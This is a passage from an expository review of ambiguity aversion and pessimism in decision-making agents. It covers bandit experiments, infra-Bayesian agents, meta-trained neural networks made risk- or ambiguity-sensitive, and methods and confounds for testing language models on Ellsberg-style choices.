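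Pessimism about the noise also affects how the agent interprets results. Suppose it starts with equal weights, tries the new project and gets a return of 1. If it assumes the noise averages −0.5, this return raises its confidence in the high return to 73 per cent. If it assumes the noise averages 0.5, its confidence drops to 27 per cent. An assumption that makes the project less attractive today can therefore make today's result stronger evidence for continuing, so it isn't obvious in advance which assumption is worse.

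In the full model, the agent switches to the safe project when its confidence falls below a cut-off, and the cut-off rises with ambiguity aversion. It rises further if an expert provides unambiguous information about the new project, because the agent then has less need to learn by trying it. The expert is most valuable when the agent would choose the new project anyway but lacks strong evidence for it.

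Greater ambiguity can make an agent learn for longer or stop it from learning at all. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), Epstein and Ji let an agent pay for noisy signals before it bets on one of two urns. The first is half red. The second leans towards red or blue by a known amount, but the direction is ambiguous. If the ambiguity is large enough, the agent bets on the first urn without sampling. Below that threshold, greater ambiguity makes it sample for longer, because it needs more evidence before its worst-case belief favours one colour. If it samples at all, it always ends up betting on the second urn.

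Georgalos and Hey (2019), in *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, tested this theory on 114 people, who bought information in 64 per cent of rounds. In 14 per cent of those rounds, they bet on the half-red bag, which should never happen under the theory. A higher price for information also did not shorten sampling when the second bag leaned only slightly. In a statistical comparison, the theory described 53 per cent of the subjects better than a Bayesian model did, so it seems at best to describe some people.

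### A minimum over credible hypotheses

A designer can limit an agent's pessimism by having it ignore hypotheses it finds implausible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that takes the minimum expected value over its most credible hypotheses. In the earlier example, a safe arm pays 0.5, and a second arm has a favourable hypothesis weighted 0.9 and an unfavourable one weighted 0.1. If the agent must keep enough hypotheses to cover 95 per cent of its posterior, it keeps both and stays with the safe arm. If it needs to cover only 90 per cent, it drops the unfavourable hypothesis and pulls the second arm.

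Neither weight changes while the agent pulls only the safe arm, so the cut-off matters more than it would for an observer who receives data whatever it does. IUCB avoids getting stuck on the safe arm by being optimistic across hypotheses.

The second bandit problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* shows how this kind of pessimism can both help and hurt. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that looks better also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives the reward of 1 more often, but it assumes the worse of the two kinds of world.

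In the paper's implementation, the agent stores its beliefs as a short list of affine measures. The list needs only the corners of the set, because the minimum always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new ones. With a single measure, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandits, so any differences in the trap bandit should come from the worst-case rule. The table gives the results for agents that always pick the arm with the highest current value.

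| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian with a prior of 99 per cent | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian with a prior of 1 per cent | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1 per cent | Bayesian with a prior of 1 per cent | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These numbers are easier to interpret as counts of mistakes. They imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of a trapped arm. Each such pull then adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically made one, while the misinformed Bayesian made more than 60. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it 99 times out of 100.

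It kept doing so because the lower-reward arm behaves identically in both kinds of world, so its rewards give no evidence about whether the other arm is trapped. Thompson sampling explores more, but the misinformed Bayesian still had a median regret of 595.2 when using it.

The worst-case rule saves the designer less work than one might infer from the gap between 9.6 and 609.6. A Bayesian that knows which arm gives a reward more often values that arm at 0.7 minus 10 times the probability of a risky world, so it prefers the other arm, worth 0.3, when that probability is above 4 per cent. A prior of 5 per cent would therefore have led to the same cautious choice as the worst-case rule and the same loss of reward in safe worlds. A designer who can't judge whether the probability of a risky world is above or below 4 per cent has a reason to use the worst-case rule, but one who can does not need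 it.

The paper also tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize. The agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy, taking only the opaque box when accuracy was above 55 per cent. But it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The implementation covers problems with small hypothesis spaces and states that do not change, and the paper acknowledges that its regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of rounds.

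### Training each kind of caution into a network

Both attitudes can also come from training, without an explicit rule for making choices. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) start from meta-learning, in which a neural network with memory is trained on many tasks that differ in some hidden feature. A network trained to maximise average reward learns to act like a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of tasks. They change this training in one way to produce risk sensitivity and in another to produce ambiguity sensitivity.

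For risk, they made the simulator's outcomes depend on the network's value estimates. After each action, the simulator drew several possible outcomes and selected one with probability proportional to exp(βV), where V is the value the network assigned to the outcome. With a negative β, the simulator oversamples low-value outcomes. This is the same tilt as in the worst-case distribution behind entropic risk, with β equal to −1/θ. Since the agent doesn't add back a penalty for the tilt, its discount for a small spread in rewards is about twice that of entropic risk.

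The networks chose between an urn of ten white marbles, each worth 0, and a mixed urn with green marbles worth 1 and red ones worth −1. If the mixed urn holds seven green and three red marbles, its real average is 0.4. With β at −1, a network that estimated the marbles' values correctly would experience an average of about −0.52 in training. At that β, a mixed urn of ten green and red marbles would need nine green ones to be worth choosing.

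The trained networks behaved roughly as this suggests. Across all 66 possible mixed urns, networks trained with β = −1 chose the white urn most of the time, and a higher β moved choices towards the mixed urn. In another test, the networks had to learn the urns' contents over 20 draws. Their choices changed little after about the eighth draw. Those trained with a negative β remained risk averse even with more information about the contents, because their caution came from training on distorted odds.

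To study ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 networks separately on red, white and green marbles, then trained another network that saw only the average and spread of their value estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the first 20 had never seen and therefore disagreed about. This network learned to treat disagreement as a bad sign when blue marbles had a negative reward, and to seek it out when the reward was positive.

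The test used yellow marbles, which were new to every network. As the number of yellow marbles grew, the 20 networks disagreed more. The network with bad experiences of blue marbles increasingly chose the familiar urn, while the one with good experiences increasingly chose the unfamiliar urn. In a grid world, similar networks collected more unfamiliar grey marbles after good experiences with blue ones than after bad experiences. The averse network also missed a few more of the valuable green marbles, partly because it steered around the grey ones.

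These results show that a network can learn to respond to novelty, but it is less clear that the response is ambiguity aversion. A Bayesian agent that had lost points on blue marbles might expect yellow ones to be bad too. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that swapping the prizes for two colours would reveal such a prior, but none of their experiments does this.

They also describe learning as reducing ambiguity to risk. This is true for a marble with a fixed reward, because the networks' predictions would converge after enough experience, but not for the interval bandit, which has no fixed chance for the predictions to converge on.

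### Testing language models

Language models' choices pose the same problem of interpretation, because the models learn from text that includes both Ellsberg's problem and people's answers to it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered several small open models a choice between a known even chance and an urn with unknown odds. Most chose the known option almost every time, so they appeared much more ambiguity-averse than people usually are. A steering method meant to induce sadness moved Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B closer to neutrality, so the preference is not entirely stable even within one model.

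A preference for the option with known odds is not enough to show ambiguity aversion, because a pessimistic prior would also produce it. A test of a language model needs both of Ellsberg's choices and a check that the pattern holds when the colours are swapped.

The order of the options could also produce Ellsberg's pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely satisfied the axioms of utility theory it tested, but tended to pick by position when two options were nearly identical. In Ellsberg's problem, a model that considers red and black equally likely should be indifferent between them. If it always picked the first option, it would show this pattern whenever the experimenter listed "red" and "black or yellow" first.

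The models in that study did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the ranking of the first two. This is different from the independence axiom that Allais's problem tests, and failing one is not evidence of failing the other.

A model might also reproduce a familiar answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses a question that Ellsberg designed, and any economics texts in a model's training data probably include versions of it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests for copying more directly. Before choosing whether to accept coin-toss lotteries, models read either that most people in an experiment accepted nearly all of them or that most people rejected several, with the number of participants given as 43 or 10,583. If a model's choices follow the majority it read about, they reveal little about its own attitude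 to risk. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) instead changes the structure of a gamble with infinite expected value, to test whether a model that makes human-like bids also evaluates the changed versions coherently.

Tests of axioms can establish whether a set of choices is coherent, which is how *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents them. They do not identify the process that produced the choices, and a single question about an urn does not show how a model would respond to evidence. An experimenter could show the model draws from the urn and ask it to price bets on both colours after each one. If the two prices added up to much less than the prize at first, and the gap closed as the draws accumulated, that would be evidence of ambiguity aversion. If the gap was just as large for an urn of known composition,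 risk aversion would be the better explanation.
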